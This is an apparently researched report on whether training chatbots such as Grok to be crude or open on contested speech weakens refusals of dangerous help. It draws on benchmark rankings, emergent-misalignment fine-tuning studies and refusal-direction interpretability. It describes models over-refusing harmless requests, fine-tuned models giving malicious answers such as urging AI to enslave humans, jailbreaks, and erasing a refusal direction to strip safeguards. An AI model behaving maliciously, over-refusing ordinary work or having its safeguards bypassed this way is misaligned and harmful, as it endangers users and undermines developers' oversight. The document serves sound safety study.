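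SpeechMap's judging is imprecise. When the project compared possible judges, most matched the original judge's verdicts on slightly less than 80% of answers, though the disagreements largely cancelled out in a model's total. The project then replaced its OpenAI judge with Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly to save money. This is awkward because an xAI model is grading xAI's competitors, and the change lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 35% to 29%. But Claude was near the bottom under both judges, so the overall pattern is the same.

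SpeechMap measures whether a model will argue for an unpopular position when asked. A model can do this politely, so the score covers only part of what offensive-speech limits forbid and is weak evidence of whether the model has a crude persona.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models give dangerous help, using 500 requests written by people experienced in attacking models' safeguards. The requests cover weapons, terrorism and political violence, and crime such as fraud, but not cyberattacks. They use adversarial tactics, so the benchmark tests how well models keep refusing when someone tries to get round their refusals.

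Each request comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about the model's response, such as whether it names specific chemical precursors for explosives. Three judge models answer each question, and the majority decides. A response with two yeses out of five scores 40. The model's risk score is the average over all requests, from 0 to 100, and lower is safer.

Each request also has a harmless version. In one pair, about a famous 1950 robbery in Boston, the adversarial version asks for a modernized retelling that explains how the thieves defeat current security systems, and the harmless version asks only what happened. A model's over-refusal score is the share of harmless versions it refuses, so a model that refuses everything does badly on it. The score doesn't measure offensive speech.

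### The rankings disagree about who is open

The table adds two sources that cover Grok 4. In 2025, The Future of Free Speech, a group that studies free expression, gave models more than 500 prompts on sensitive political and social issues and ranked eight of the models by openness. HarmBench is a public set of harmful requests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) collected the HarmBench scores from Stanford's HELM project in November 2025. The FORTRESS scores come from Scale AI's leaderboard, *Fortress*, last updated in September 2025. The sources often tested different models from the same developer, so each cell names the model.

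| Developer | Openness on contested issues, place out of 8 | FORTRESS risk score (lower is safer) | HarmBench score (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1st: Grok 4 | Not ranked | 0.40: Grok 4 |
| OpenAI | 2nd: GPT-5 | 16.0: o3; 53.0: GPT-4.1 | 0.98: GPT-5 |
| Anthropic | 3rd: Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.4: Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.92: Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Google | 4th: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
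| Meta | 5th: Llama 4 | 40.1: Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66: Llama 4 Maverick |
| Mistral AI | 6th: Mistral Medium 3.1 | 56.1: Mixtral 8x22B | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 7th: DeepSeek-V3.1 | 74.4: DeepSeek R1 | 0.47: DeepSeek R1 |
| Alibaba | 8th: Qwen3-235B | 56.4: Qwen 2.5 72B | Not tested |

In this table, openness and dangerous help don't always go together. GPT-5 was the second most open model on contested issues and had the best HarmBench score. It also scored 0.97 on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so it didn't get its HarmBench score by refusing anything that sounded alarming. DeepSeek's models showed the reverse pattern. V3.1 often refused politically sensitive topics, while R1 had the worst risk score on FORTRESS and did almost as badly as Grok 4 on HarmBench.

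But SpeechMap ranks the developers very differently. On its first leaderboard of 19 labs, xAI came first, Mistral second and Google seventh, while OpenAI was 16th and Anthropic 18th. With that ranking, the pattern looks much more like what spillover predicts. Mistral and Google are fairly open on speech, and it is fairly easy to get dangerous help from their models, while Anthropic is strict on both. OpenAI fits less well, because GPT-4.1 has a much worse risk score than o3.

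The two measures of openness may disagree because SpeechMap averages all the models a lab released over six months, giving the newest the most weight, whereas The Future of Free Speech tested one model from each lab. Their prompts also differ. Calculating a correlation from eight developers would be pointless because the result could change depending on which list of prompts is used.

The sources agree about Grok 4, which ranked at or near the top for contentious speech and at the bottom for refusing harmful requests. It also came last of eight models in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), scoring 0.40 to GPT-5's 0.93. That benchmark covers hundreds of kinds of risk, though, and weapons are a small part of it. Qwen3-235B, which was the strictest about politics, was also fairly strict about harm in general. It scored 0.79 on the same benchmark, ahead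 of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

A later comparison, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), suggests that less edgy chatbots can share Grok's weakness. In it, Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were both far cheaper to jailbreak into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks than the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models.

### Why a pattern across developers would prove little

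Even if every ranking agreed that the most outspoken models were also the most dangerous, developers' carelessness about both limits could explain the pattern as well as spillover from one limit to the other could. Similarly, a cautious company that taught its model to refuse anything that might cause trouble would make it both less outspoken and less dangerous. Effort on safety is therefore a confounder, a common cause that can make two things look as if one leads to the other.

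DeepSeek is a useful comparison because its models refuse some political subjects for reasons that probably have more to do with Chinese restrictions than with safety. The models did not strongly resist requests for dangerous help, so a strict limit on some kinds of speech doesn't automatically bring a strict limit on dangerous help. However, the political refusals cover a narrow set of topics, and DeepSeek could have trained them separately from everything else.

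Political refusals vary by country even within a single model. For *An Export We Don’t Want*, the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, tested ten models from six developers, including xAI, on requests for political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict such criticism and 14% of requests about countries that don't. Some refusals cited safety concerns. A model can thus refuse to mock one head of government "for safety" but mock another, so any single score for openness is a rough summary.

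Comparing models from one developer reduces the problem, because the company's general attitude to safety should change less. FORTRESS scores vary widely within companies. OpenAI's o3 scored 16.0 and its GPT-4.1 scored 53.0, a gap about as large as the one between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Knight and colleagues suggest that o3 and related models may benefit from being trained to reason about the safety rules before they answer.

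Anthropic's models come closest to showing a link between limits:

| Claude model | Risk score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| 3.7 Sonnet | 38.0 | 4.5% |
| Sonnet 4 | 24.4 | 5.0% |
| Opus 4 | 27.6 | 2.5% |

Anthropic greatly reduced needless refusals between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the model also became much easier to trick into giving dangerous help. Anthropic ranks well on safety, so neglect is an unlikely explanation. A shared mechanism behind both kinds of refusal seems more likely. Claude Opus 4 then refused even fewer harmless requests than 3.7 Sonnet and was also safer, so better training can evidently weaken that link.

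This evidence concerns harmless questions about dangerous subjects, which resemble weapons requests much more than jokes about politicians do. A model that starts refusing fewer questions about the history of a bombing might well also refuse fewer requests for help with bombs, even if loosening its limits on jokes or slurs would have no such effect. The comparison also doesn't involve an edgy persona, since Claude stayed polite throughout.

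### OpenAI loosens its rules on speech

In 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to give more weight to intellectual freedom while keeping its bans on hazardous detail. This written policy has the combination xAI says it wants, although OpenAI's chatbot is not known for being edgy.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's models became more open in practice. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, checked five of them against the April edition, which includes the principle that "no topic is off limits". All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers count these refusals as a breach of OpenAI's rules, though one could also defend them on grounds of factual accuracy. OpenAI's low place on SpeechMap also suggests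 that its models did not become especially permissive, but GPT-5's place in the other ranking suggests the opposite.

The same models all still declined to explain how to build a firearm from household items when asked for help making self-defence tools in a dangerous area. OpenAI's case shows that a developer can write the two limits separately and keep one strict. It isn't a clean test of whether loosening one limit loosens the other, because it is unclear how much the models' behaviour on speech had changed, and OpenAI changed much else between models.

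Zhang and colleagues also compared Grok 4 with eleven other models. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values, such as creativity and moral instruction, then studied the requests on which the models disagreed most. All twelve models refused more often on sensitive subjects, including politics and chemical and biological safety. OpenAI's models gave flat refusals unusually often on chemistry, and Claude Opus 4 did so on biology because Anthropic had added a separate classifier that blocks such requests. That classifier also blocked a harmless plan for studying synthetic biology.

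Grok 4 stood out more for what it was willing to say. It and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often gave outlier answers, meaning answers that differed sharply from those of at least nine of the other eleven models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's outliers tended to be more moralistic. When a user asked for a shocking comedy routine about mental illness and suicide, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote one. When an undecided voter demanded a one-sided recommendation, Grok 4 backed Kamala Harris and GPT-4.1 backed Joe Biden.

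These examples suggest that Grok was loose on speech, but not uniquely so. The study provides only weak evidence about help with weapons. The researchers used Claude models and OpenAI's o3 to write the requests, and those models' safeguards blocked many of the most dangerous ones. Serious chemical and biological requests are therefore scarce in the data, and a high refusal rate on the remaining requests may partly reflect excessive caution.

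### Hermes 4 sets out to refuse less

Nous Research, which releases models that anyone can download, went much further than OpenAI. It built the largest version of Hermes 4 on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, describes the family as "neutrally-aligned", and treats a low refusal rate as an achievement. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RefusalBench, a test with 166 prompts covering 32 kinds of request that leading models usually refuse. A model scores higher the more it answers, except in three categories where it earns credit for refusing: specific harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm.

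| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 16.7 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |

Only Hermes 4 scored above Grok 4, but we can't tell from the total whether Grok 4's score reflects looser limits on offensive speech, dangerous help or both. A model that wrote every insult and refused every weapons request could get the same score as one that did the opposite. The scores would have to be separated by type of speech and hazard to help show whether loosening one limit loosens the other.

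Hermes 4 is also a poor test because Nous didn't set out to loosen speech alone. The company rewards refusals in three categories, and weapons aren't among them, so greater willingness to help with weapons would fit its aims and needn't be a side effect of loosening speech. Meta's own Llama 3.1 405B, which shares Hermes's foundation, was one of the more robust models on FORTRESS, with a risk score of 20.6. Models with the same foundation can evidently differ greatly in what they refuse, but Nous trained Hermes on about five million examples of many kinds of tasks, so one can't attribute the difference to looser limits on speech.

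The DeepSeek figures give reason for caution about hazard scores in general. R1 refused more of Nous's requests than Gemini did, yet it was the easiest model to exploit on FORTRESS. The two tests used different versions of R1, which may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that R1 often refuses a plain request but complies when jailbroken, as Boaz Barak of OpenAI remarked when he compared it with Grok 4.

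### Cases where only one limit changed

A better experiment would change only the speech limit and keep the developer and underlying model the same. The closest example here is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that the AI search company Perplexity retrained to answer questions that are censored in China. Both versions share the original model's safety training, so that training can't explain a difference between them. If R1 1776 gave more help with weapons than the original R1, and Perplexity had used no weapons examples in the retraining, that would be good evidence of spillover.

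A comparison on FORTRESS might miss the effect, however, because DeepSeek R1 started with a risk score of 74.4, so its safeguards were already weak and had little room to weaken further. Plain weapons requests would be a more sensitive test, since R1 does refuse some of those. Even a clear result would be better evidence about a shared mechanism than about persona, because a model can answer factually about Tiananmen Square without adopting a rude persona.

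xAI carried out a similar change on Grok itself. Grok 4 Fast scored only about 78% on SpeechMap when it came out, while xAI's models usually score above 90%. Somebody at xAI saw the result and asked the project to test again after the company had rewritten the system prompt to reduce refusals. The score rose from 77.5% to 94.1% when the model reasoned before answering, and from 77.9% to 97.9% when it answered directly. Since xAI had changed only the prompt, carelessness in training can't account for the rise.

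SpeechMap did not report testing weapons requests before and after the prompt change, so its results do not show whether the new prompt also loosened the limit on dangerous help. xAI's model card for Grok 4 Fast had reported that the model answered almost no openly criminal requests. Repeating that test with the new prompt would have shown whether the model then answered more of them.

The initial fall may have come from training on examples of correct refusals, which xAI first described for Grok 4 Fast. If that training also made the model refuse contentious political requests, tightening one limit tightened the other. But the original system prompt could equally have caused the fall, and the new prompt's success makes that more likely.

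Grok 4.20's results suggest more strongly that one limit can change without the other. With reasoning, the model completed 98.2% of the requests in SpeechMap's later update, while xAI reported that it answered practically none of the harmful requests in xAI's own conversational test. The July version of Grok 4 was just as open on speech but did much worse on HarmBench. The hazard tests differ, but xAI appears to have tightened weapons refusals considerably without making the reasoning model more reluctant to argue a controversial case.

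Without reasoning, Grok 4.20 completed only 62.6% of SpeechMap's requests. SpeechMap suggests that xAI may have tuned the behaviour only in reasoning mode, or that training for reasoning changed other behaviour by accident. A shared mechanism could also explain the gap if xAI's refusal training affected both modes but its training on harmless requests worked properly in only one. Under that mechanism, training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it refuse political speech, unless the developer teaches it to tell the two apart. Testing weapons requests in both modes, with the same system prompt, could show whether the mode that refuses more political speech also refuses more weapons requests.

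## Experiments on whether training a crude or edgy tone spreads to harmful behaviour

Researchers can avoid the problems of comparing finished products by training copies of one model on different answers. The best-known experiment of this kind used faulty computer code rather than crude language, but it showed that training a model on one narrow fault can change its answers on unrelated subjects.

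### A malicious model that still refuses

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first released their finding in February 2025 and published a fuller account in Nature, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband, and praised Nazi ideology.

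The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of test questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow data.

They also trained three other kinds of model for comparison. One learned from secure code, and another from the same insecure code, but in conversations where the user had asked for the flaws, for example to use in teaching. The third learned to comply with harmful requests. None became malicious in the same way.

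The comparison with requested flaws is informative because the code was the same and only the assistant's apparent motive differed. Betley and colleagues infer that a model learns from the intent its training answers imply. By that logic, an insult the user asks for, as in a comedy roast, should affect a model's character less than an unprompted one.

Betley and colleagues report that the insecure-code models usually kept refusing explicit harmful requests, while the models trained to comply answered such requests without becoming broadly malicious. A model can therefore have either a nasty character or a willingness to help with serious harm without having the other. Even if edgy training gave a model a nasty character, it might still refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent.

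Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 and Grok 4's nerve-agent answers, which showed no sign of malice, could likewise have had separate causes.

However, the Nature article gives no refusal rates. A model that refused 97% of harmful requests before training and 90% afterwards would still usually refuse, but would give dangerous help more than three times as often.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) raises the opposite worry with a hypothetical example in which a defence ministry could fine-tune a model to avoid excessive refusals and end up with one that deceives users and sabotages systems. The comparison in Nature counts against this, since training a model to comply did not make it broadly malicious.

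### A "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o

In June 2025, OpenAI researchers looked inside misaligned models for the cause of the misalignment (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They first reproduced the effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice instead of code. The advice consisted of wrong answers to 6,000 generated questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but correct answers to the same questions did not.

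To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each responding to a particular kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers. They then artificially raised each one in the original GPT-4o, a technique called steering, and checked whether the model became misaligned. This left ten features that caused misalignment when raised and reduced it in the fine-tuned models when lowered.

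The most powerful of the ten, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. When they raised its activity, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character, and when they lowered it in the misaligned models, most of the misalignment went away. The rise in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including bad ones, and that training on wrong answers makes the bad ones more prominent because such characters would plausibly give them.

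Several of the other features concern sarcasm. Three of them respond most strongly, in chat data, to instructions to be a sarcastic assistant, and GPT-4o misbehaved when the researchers amplified them. xAI has promoted Grok as sarcastic since 2023, so this may be the most direct route from its advertised manner to harmful behaviour. But one of these features responds mainly to long satirical passages of reckless advice, which are unlike jokes about a politician. Spillover would also require training on sarcasm to produce harm, whereas the researchers found sarcasm after training models on bad advice.

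Another hint came from an OpenAI experiment on o3-mini, a reasoning model. When the team rewarded a version of the model for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a different character, such as a "bad boy persona" or an "edgy persona". OpenAI notes in its summary that misalignment after this kind of training was strongest in a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

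Training a model not to refuse did not by itself make it broadly misaligned, though. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer everything scored 7% for misalignment before any training on wrong answers. Its bad answers were confined to a few areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

The main score in this research covers malicious, illegal or unethical answers to 44 questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. It doesn't measure how often a steered model helps someone who asks for a weapon. The "toxic persona" feature activates strongly on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. That makes a link with dangerous help plausible, but a feature can activate on a jailbreak without being the reason the jailbreak works.

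### Two thousand factual answers with swearing

The experiment closest to a test of edginess changed only the language of harmless answers. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* examines what happens when training data breaks a chatbot's usual manners but most people would not consider it immoral. The author first considered sexually explicit material, but many suitable models did not already refuse it reliably enough. Swearing worked better because ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3.1 all avoided it, even when asked to imitate a drill sergeant, unless told very directly to swear.

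The author had a model answer "tell me about" questions on topics from Wikipedia, then had another model add frequent swearing while keeping the facts. Two models checked the results and rejected any that insulted the reader, disparaged a culture or added speculation. The author fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on the roughly 2,000 remaining answers, and trained a second copy on the original clean answers for comparison.

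Both copies then answered the questions from the insecure-code research. The model that graded the answers for alignment was biased against swearing. For example, it gave 10 out of 100 to a foul-mouthed but harmless description of the Svalbard seed vault, written for a bored user. The author switched to other graders and told them profanity was acceptable, which reduced the bias but did not remove it.

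The author therefore reviewed the 75 lowest-rated answers by hand, and family members checked ten of those judgements. Only 10 of the 75 were clearly malicious, and 2 were selfish but not malicious. The author found no malicious answers from the copy trained on clean text.

These 75 answers were the swearing model's worst-rated, so ten in 75 is not its overall rate of misbehaviour. The figure does show that the automatic grader greatly exaggerated the problem. Any test of whether an edgy model is dangerous runs the same risk, because a grader that marks answers down for their tone can make rudeness and harm appear linked when they aren't.

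Most of the answers were what you might expect from a person who swears a lot. The model insulted a bored user and then offered to help them out of their rut. Its plans for ruling the world were often far-left, with a global minimum wage and a near-total ban on fossil fuels. A few answers were more sinister. When offered one wish, the model asked for help finding a woman who had left it and said it didn't care what that took. The author thought even the harmful answers resembled ordinary human unpleasantness more than the cartoonish evil of the models trained on insecure code.

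This supports the first half of the persona explanation, since training on a manner of speaking also changed the model's character. The second half is that the new character gives more dangerous help, but this one was mostly harmless, and the author did not measure weapons refusals. A character who swears constantly could either explain how to make sarin or refuse.

The experiment also tested a narrower kind of edginess than Grok's. The checks removed answers that showed hostility or contempt for other cultures, which are closer to what people objected to in Grok's posts. Training on such answers might produce a worse character. The swearing model was less coherent than before. The clean copy learned from a larger set of answers because the author did not remove those whose profane versions had failed the checks, though the author doubts that this mattered much.

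### Unpopular tastes and lavatory humour

Training a model on harmless but off-putting behaviour other than swearing can also have side effects. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* recounts Anders Woodruff's (2025) finding that training a model to express unpopular aesthetic preferences caused emergent misalignment, while training on popular ones did not.

In another experiment from the same post, the author had Claude write 200 correct and harmless answers about excrement, such as advising a new cat owner to buy a litter box. Another copy of Claude checked them and found nothing harmful. The author then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-4.1 model, on the answers and asked it eight questions 200 times each. Harmful answers were rare but included a wish to hack into government systems and advice to mix household cleaning products.

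The paper *Position* (2026) tested both kinds of data again, with 150 answers to each of eight questions. After training on unpopular tastes, 54 of the 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned. After training on scatological answers, 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) were. The paper compares these rates with the 4.0% that other researchers measured after training on deliberately misaligned code. The comparison is rough because separate research groups measured the rates, but it suggests that training data need not be malicious to produce misaligned answers.

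A commenter on the scatological post suggested one explanation: a model has already learned how chatbots normally talk, so training it on answers nothing like that pushes it towards some other character, and the nearest one is the "evil version of ChatGPT" that people try to bring out with jailbreaks. If so, edgy training would be risky simply because its answers are unlike a normal assistant's.

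However, strangeness alone doesn't seem to be enough. Another commenter rewrote the scatological answers in mystical language, describing a litter box and its owner as "undivided awareness". At the start of training, the model was at least as unlikely to produce these answers as the scatological ones, but training on them caused less misalignment. The effect may also depend on what the answers suggest about the speaker.

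### Why an edgy model needs a polite twin

Fine-tuning on benign data can also erode a model's refusals, even when the person doing the training doesn't intend it, as Qi and colleagues found in 2023. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found the same kind of damage in hate speech. Researchers trained Mistral and Llama models on Dolly, a general set of instructions and answers, and then asked for hateful content. When the Mistral model complied, its answers became more toxic on average and more variable, ranging from mildly offensive to extremely toxic.

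An experiment on edgy training therefore needs a neutral control, which is a copy of the model trained in the same way on polite answers to the same questions. Suppose a model answers 2% of weapons requests before training and 8% after learning from crude answers. If the polite copy rises to 7%, crudeness accounts for only one of the six added percentage points, but without that copy the experimenter would attribute all six to crudeness.

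Training may also leave the polite copy unharmed. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the datasets used in this field don't produce comparable misalignment. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) found that the damage depended on the model. They trained copies of four models on secure or insecure code and had GPT-4o rate the alignment of the copies' answers to open-ended questions, with 100 as the best score.

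| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code didn't lower either OpenAI model's score, but it lowered Qwen3's by eleven points, about a third as much as insecure code did. A control run on one model therefore can't replace a control run on another.

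The control should match the edgy data in other ways. Habibe and Jin (2025) report in *Accidental Misalignment* that the structure and language of apparently benign datasets can make a model easier to attack. If the crude answers were also shorter, their length might cause some of the change. The scatological experiment had a similar problem. A copy trained on ordinary answers to the same questions gave fewer harmful answers than the copy trained on scatological ones, but the scatological answers were further from what the model would normally write, so training on them also changed the model more.

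Small differences on the usual test questions should be treated with particular caution. In a comment on the scatological post, Owain Evans, who supervised the insecure-code research, said that fine-tuning can produce 1–2% misaligned answers even with benign data. That would be a substantial part of the 4.5% in the later test.

Fine-tuning can also leave a model too incoherent to judge. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning made some safe answers unsafe and others so confused that safety ratings were unreliable. A model that gives a garbled reply to a weapons request has failed to refuse, but the reply may not help anyone build a weapon.

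### Teaching a model a character, then asking for harm

Research on role-play comes closer to testing both halves of the persona explanation. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) fine-tuned three models with seven to nine billion parameters to play ten characters and tested them on public sets of harmful requests. With the standard training methods, the models became worse at refusing when they played Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, and also when they played Stephen Hawking.

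Hawking serves as an accidental control because he does not sneer at rules. The loss of refusals in his case must therefore have another cause, such as the general effect of fine-tuning or the habit of staying in character whatever the user asks. Playing a villain may still weaken refusals further, but the researchers present Hawking and Gaston as illustrations. A reliable estimate of that extra effect would need refusal rates for many matched heroes and villains.

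*The Rise of Darkness* (2025) describes a better test of how training on villainous dialogue affects a model. Its researchers trained Llama 3 8B on role-play dialogue and varied the share that came from villains, from none to half. Safety scores fell steadily as the share rose. The model trained without villains also learned to role-play, so fine-tuning alone probably doesn't explain the trend. However, the two safety measures the researchers highlight, UB and OFF, appear to cover unfair bias and offensiveness. If so, the result shows that villainous dialogue makes a model more offensive, which is much less surprising than a rise in help with weapons would be.

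Other researchers taught models a tone while keeping the assistant's role. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained three small models to take on eleven characters, including sarcastic, impulsive and malevolent ones. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each character. A larger model followed these statements to produce sample answers, and the smaller model was trained to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote about its new character and held conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those texts too.

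In an example from Maiya and colleagues, a user asks where to buy steroids. The sarcastic version of Llama 3.1 8B mocks the user for wanting to be the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and suggests legal supplements instead. The caring, casual and poetic versions also decline, each in its own style. A model can therefore learn to mock a user and still refuse, which is what xAI says it wants from Grok. But a single example doesn't show how often the model refuses. Maiya and colleagues also define the sarcastic character as one that "deflects bad questions", so the training may have taught it to refuse as well as to mock.

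In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a small Qwen model on 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, chosen because they were both persuasive and toxic. Telling the model during training to write a mean reply usually made it less abusive later, when that instruction was absent. This is a way to teach a model crude language without making it the model's default. The researchers measured harassment and persuasiveness, so it remains unknown whether the training changed how the model responded to requests for help with weapons.

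Offensive text can even be useful in pretraining. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models pretrained partly on posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse, had a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which made them easier to steer away from toxic output. Teaching a model what abuse looks like is different from training its assistant to be abusive, so crude text in Grok's training data would be weak evidence of danger unless xAI also rewarded Grok for talking that way.

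### There may be no single bad character

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the simplest persona explanation, in which any bad training brings out the same villainous character, is too simple. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked whether the resulting models recognized themselves as harmful.

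Researchers showed the models descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which was more like them. The models trained on bad advice about finance, medicine and extreme sports chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they also often gave harmful answers. The model trained on security advice gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 97% of the questions.

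Weckauff and colleagues suggest that harmful behaviour and a model's description of itself depend on separate internal patterns. If so, Grok's manner and the way it talks about itself are poor predictors of what it will do. Only testing Grok directly with weapons requests can show whether it would help with them.

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models answer moral questions while playing 100 different people. After insecure-code training, GPT-4o gave the most extreme rating on the scale 73% of the time, up from 19%. The models' consistency when answering the same question repeatedly as the same person also fell, by 75% on average. But secure-code training reduced consistency by 60%, so most of that loss came from fine-tuning in general. An edgy model might likewise help with weapons because its training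 made it erratic, even if it never learned a stable character inclined to give such help.

A model also learns more from some characters than from others. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on short stories about people and checked whether the assistant picked up the characters' habits. Some stories featured helpful people who started talking about bees when told not to do something, and others featured dismissive people who talked about crows. The assistant was more likely to pick up the habit of talking about bees, because the helpful characters resembled it.

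This is reassuring for a polite chatbot that learns from text full of rude people. It is less reassuring for Grok, because when the researchers used a system prompt to make the assistant unhelpful, it learned more from the unhelpful characters. If the same applies to irreverence, a developer that first makes its assistant edgy could make it more likely to pick up the habits of edgy characters in later training, including characters who help with crimes.

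### From small experiments to Grok

Grok's size is no reason to dismiss these results. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports misalignment in up to 9% of answers from a Llama model with one billion parameters, so the effect does not require a large model. Betley and colleagues found that it was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o and nearly absent in weaker OpenAI models. It also varies between model families, and Google's Gemma was harder to misalign than Qwen. Nobody outside xAI can run the same training on the company's current models.

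The training is a larger difference. The swearing model was trained on only one kind of answer and had no later training, whereas a commercial developer trains tone alongside many other things. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, GPT-4o became misaligned only once a quarter of the health answers or three-quarters of the code was bad. They also reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code. xAI has trained its models on demonstrations of correct refusals since at least September 2025, which may have repaired any earlier damage.

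The amount of training also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models master the narrow task before they become misaligned. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. A developer might therefore be able to teach a crude tone and stop before the model's wider character changes. Betley and colleagues were more doubtful that stopping early would be a simple cure, because in their experiments the model kept improving at the task as misalignment grew.

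Mixing in good data may hide the problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. The models seemed largely normal on ordinary questions, but misaligned answers appeared when a question contained cues related to the harmful recipes. Similarly, a model trained to be edgy could refuse weapons requests in a neutral test but comply during a crude conversation. xAI's published refusal tests don't compare those two conditions, although a tester could compare them using the "Unhinged Mode" that Grok has offered.

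The experiments make it believable that training Grok to be crude changed its behaviour on subjects outside that training. They give much weaker support to the claim that this caused its chemical-weapon answers. The swearing model was mostly rude, and the insecure-code models, which were far more malicious, still typically refused explicit harmful requests. Of the models described here, Grok 4 in July 2025 most resembles the one that researchers trained simply to comply.

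## Whether refusals of offensive speech and of dangerous help share a mechanism inside the model

Researchers can look for a single mechanism behind both kinds of refusal when a model's developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The research described here did not examine Grok, so it shows what can happen inside a chatbot but doesn't establish what happened inside Grok.

### One direction for every refusal

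While a model processes a request, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that hold the model's working state. One can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the change from one state to another has a direction. To find a refusal direction, researchers average a model's activations on requests it refuses and on requests it answers, then subtract the second average from the first:

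refusal direction = mean activation (refused) − mean activation (answered)

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a single direction in each model's activations governed refusal in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing that direction made a model answer harmful requests it had previously refused, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests too. With the direction added, for example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

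In one of their examples, Llama 3 8B refused to write a defamatory article claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin, but wrote it after the researchers erased the direction. The same change could therefore loosen a limit on speech as well as limits on dangerous help.

However, Arditi and colleagues computed the direction by averaging over a mixture of harmful requests, which captures what the different kinds have in common. They didn't compare one kind with another. Their result shows that one change can remove many kinds of refusal at once, but a narrower change might still remove only one kind.

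### How much two directions overlap

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

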